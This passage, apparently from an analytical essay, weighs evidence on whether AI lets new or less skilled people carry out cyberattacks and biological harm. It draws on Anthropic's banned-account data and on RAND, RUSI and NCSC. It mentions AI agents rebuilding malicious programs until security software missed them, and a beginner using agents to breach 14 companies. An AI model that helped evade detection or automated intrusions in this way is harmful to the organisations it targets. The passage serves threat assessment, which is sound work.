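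Some of these attackers were not newcomers. Anthropic linked the espionage operator to a known Russian group, and the people seeking money included suspected affiliates of an established extortion group. AI let them work faster and reach more victims. The evidence that AI provided a new ability is stronger for the activist, but Anthropic only estimated what the campaign would once have required and had no comparison group. The company measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, not by how many people have become able to attack.

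### What account records can show about skill

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It assigns a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using AI during live attacks as well as to prepare for them.

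We'd expect this rise if AI were enabling less skilled people to carry out real attacks, but also if Anthropic had become better at detecting live attacks, which Guru and colleagues accept may explain part of it. They chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to analyse them, and we can't infer the total number of attackers from a share of banned accounts.

Counting accounts can also give the wrong number of people. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who would be counted as one person. In one of its weapons cases, a small team had nine accounts and would be counted as nine people.

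Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, and so accounts for about 8% of its variation. They conclude that threat analysts can no longer rely on skill to identify the most dangerous users. This may be right, but Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools. It could have underrated experts who typed short, lazy requests and overrated beginners who pasted in someone else's instructions. Such errors would weaken the correlation even if skill still mattered a great deal.

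As AI replaces more skill, victims' records will also become less useful for judging whether an attacker is skilled. Investigators used to infer an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack, but an AI agent can now do the skilled work. Anthropic therefore says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

Another gap in Anthropic's records, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, is that they cover only misuse of the company's own models, and the most capable attackers may deliberately use others. If so, the attackers in the records would be less skilled on average than attackers in general. The best evidence that AI has enabled someone new to attack is still an individual case in which investigators can see how little the person knew, such as the beginner who used AI agents to breach 14 companies.

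### Conditions that add new people

The clearest way to make someone newly capable is to supply the last skill they lack. A little help can be enough, as in the Model Y example. But the missing skill differs from person to person, and researchers often discover it only afterwards, as they did with the cloning plans in the Active Site trial. None of the real cases from 2026 clearly shows AI supplying the last skill, since investigators didn't know what each person could already do.

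When AI performs a step itself, its user doesn't need the skill for that step, so people with very different abilities can become capable of causing harm at the same time. The evidence for this is better, and includes RAND's retest and the sexual deepfakes made by teenagers. Users still have to do whatever the AI doesn't do, such as choosing a target or getting access to a laboratory. If that work is difficult, automating the rest may enable very few more people to cause harm.

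The remaining work can also become harder as others adopt the same tools. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that once attackers and defenders both use AI to find flaws, the advantage will come from what AI can't yet do. Its examples include niche skills, attacks that involve physical equipment and help from insiders. AI might therefore enable many more people to attack neglected systems, while only a few could attack well-defended ones.

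More people can also cause harm when failed attempts have little consequence, because someone who can keep trying doesn't need to be good at any one attempt. Suppose an automated attack works against three in every thousand organisations. If the attempts are independent, trying it against 1,000 organisations gives about a 95% chance of breaching at least one. A beginner who doesn't care which organisation they breach can therefore succeed with a method that would be nearly useless to a spy with one chosen target.

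The attacks the NCSC described fit this pattern. When security software detected the Russian espionage operator's malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt them until they passed unnoticed, which made detection easier to recover from. That operator was already capable, so the change let an existing attacker do more, but the same ability to retry easily could make a beginner capable for the first time.

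A failed attempt usually costs much more in a laboratory than in a cyberattack, and someone doing illegal laboratory work risks attracting attention each time they replace their materials. A novice also has to recognise that an experiment has failed, whereas an agent attacking a computer often finds out immediately. The agent can also carry out the steps itself and repeat them at little cost, while a chatbot can only advise the novice, who still has to do the work. These differences are one reason to expect AI to enable new attackers sooner in cybersecurity than in biology.

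Even where AI makes many more people capable of causing harm, only some will do so. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. That judgement is about people who are already hostile. Someone who would never spend a year learning to hack or edit video might still try it if it took ten minutes. Many makers of sexual deepfakes, for example, said they had wanted to experiment with the technology. Assuming a fixed share of willing people, such as one in a million, could therefore produce estimates that are too low for harms that become easy. The assumption seems safer for mass killing, which few people would attempt out of curiosity.
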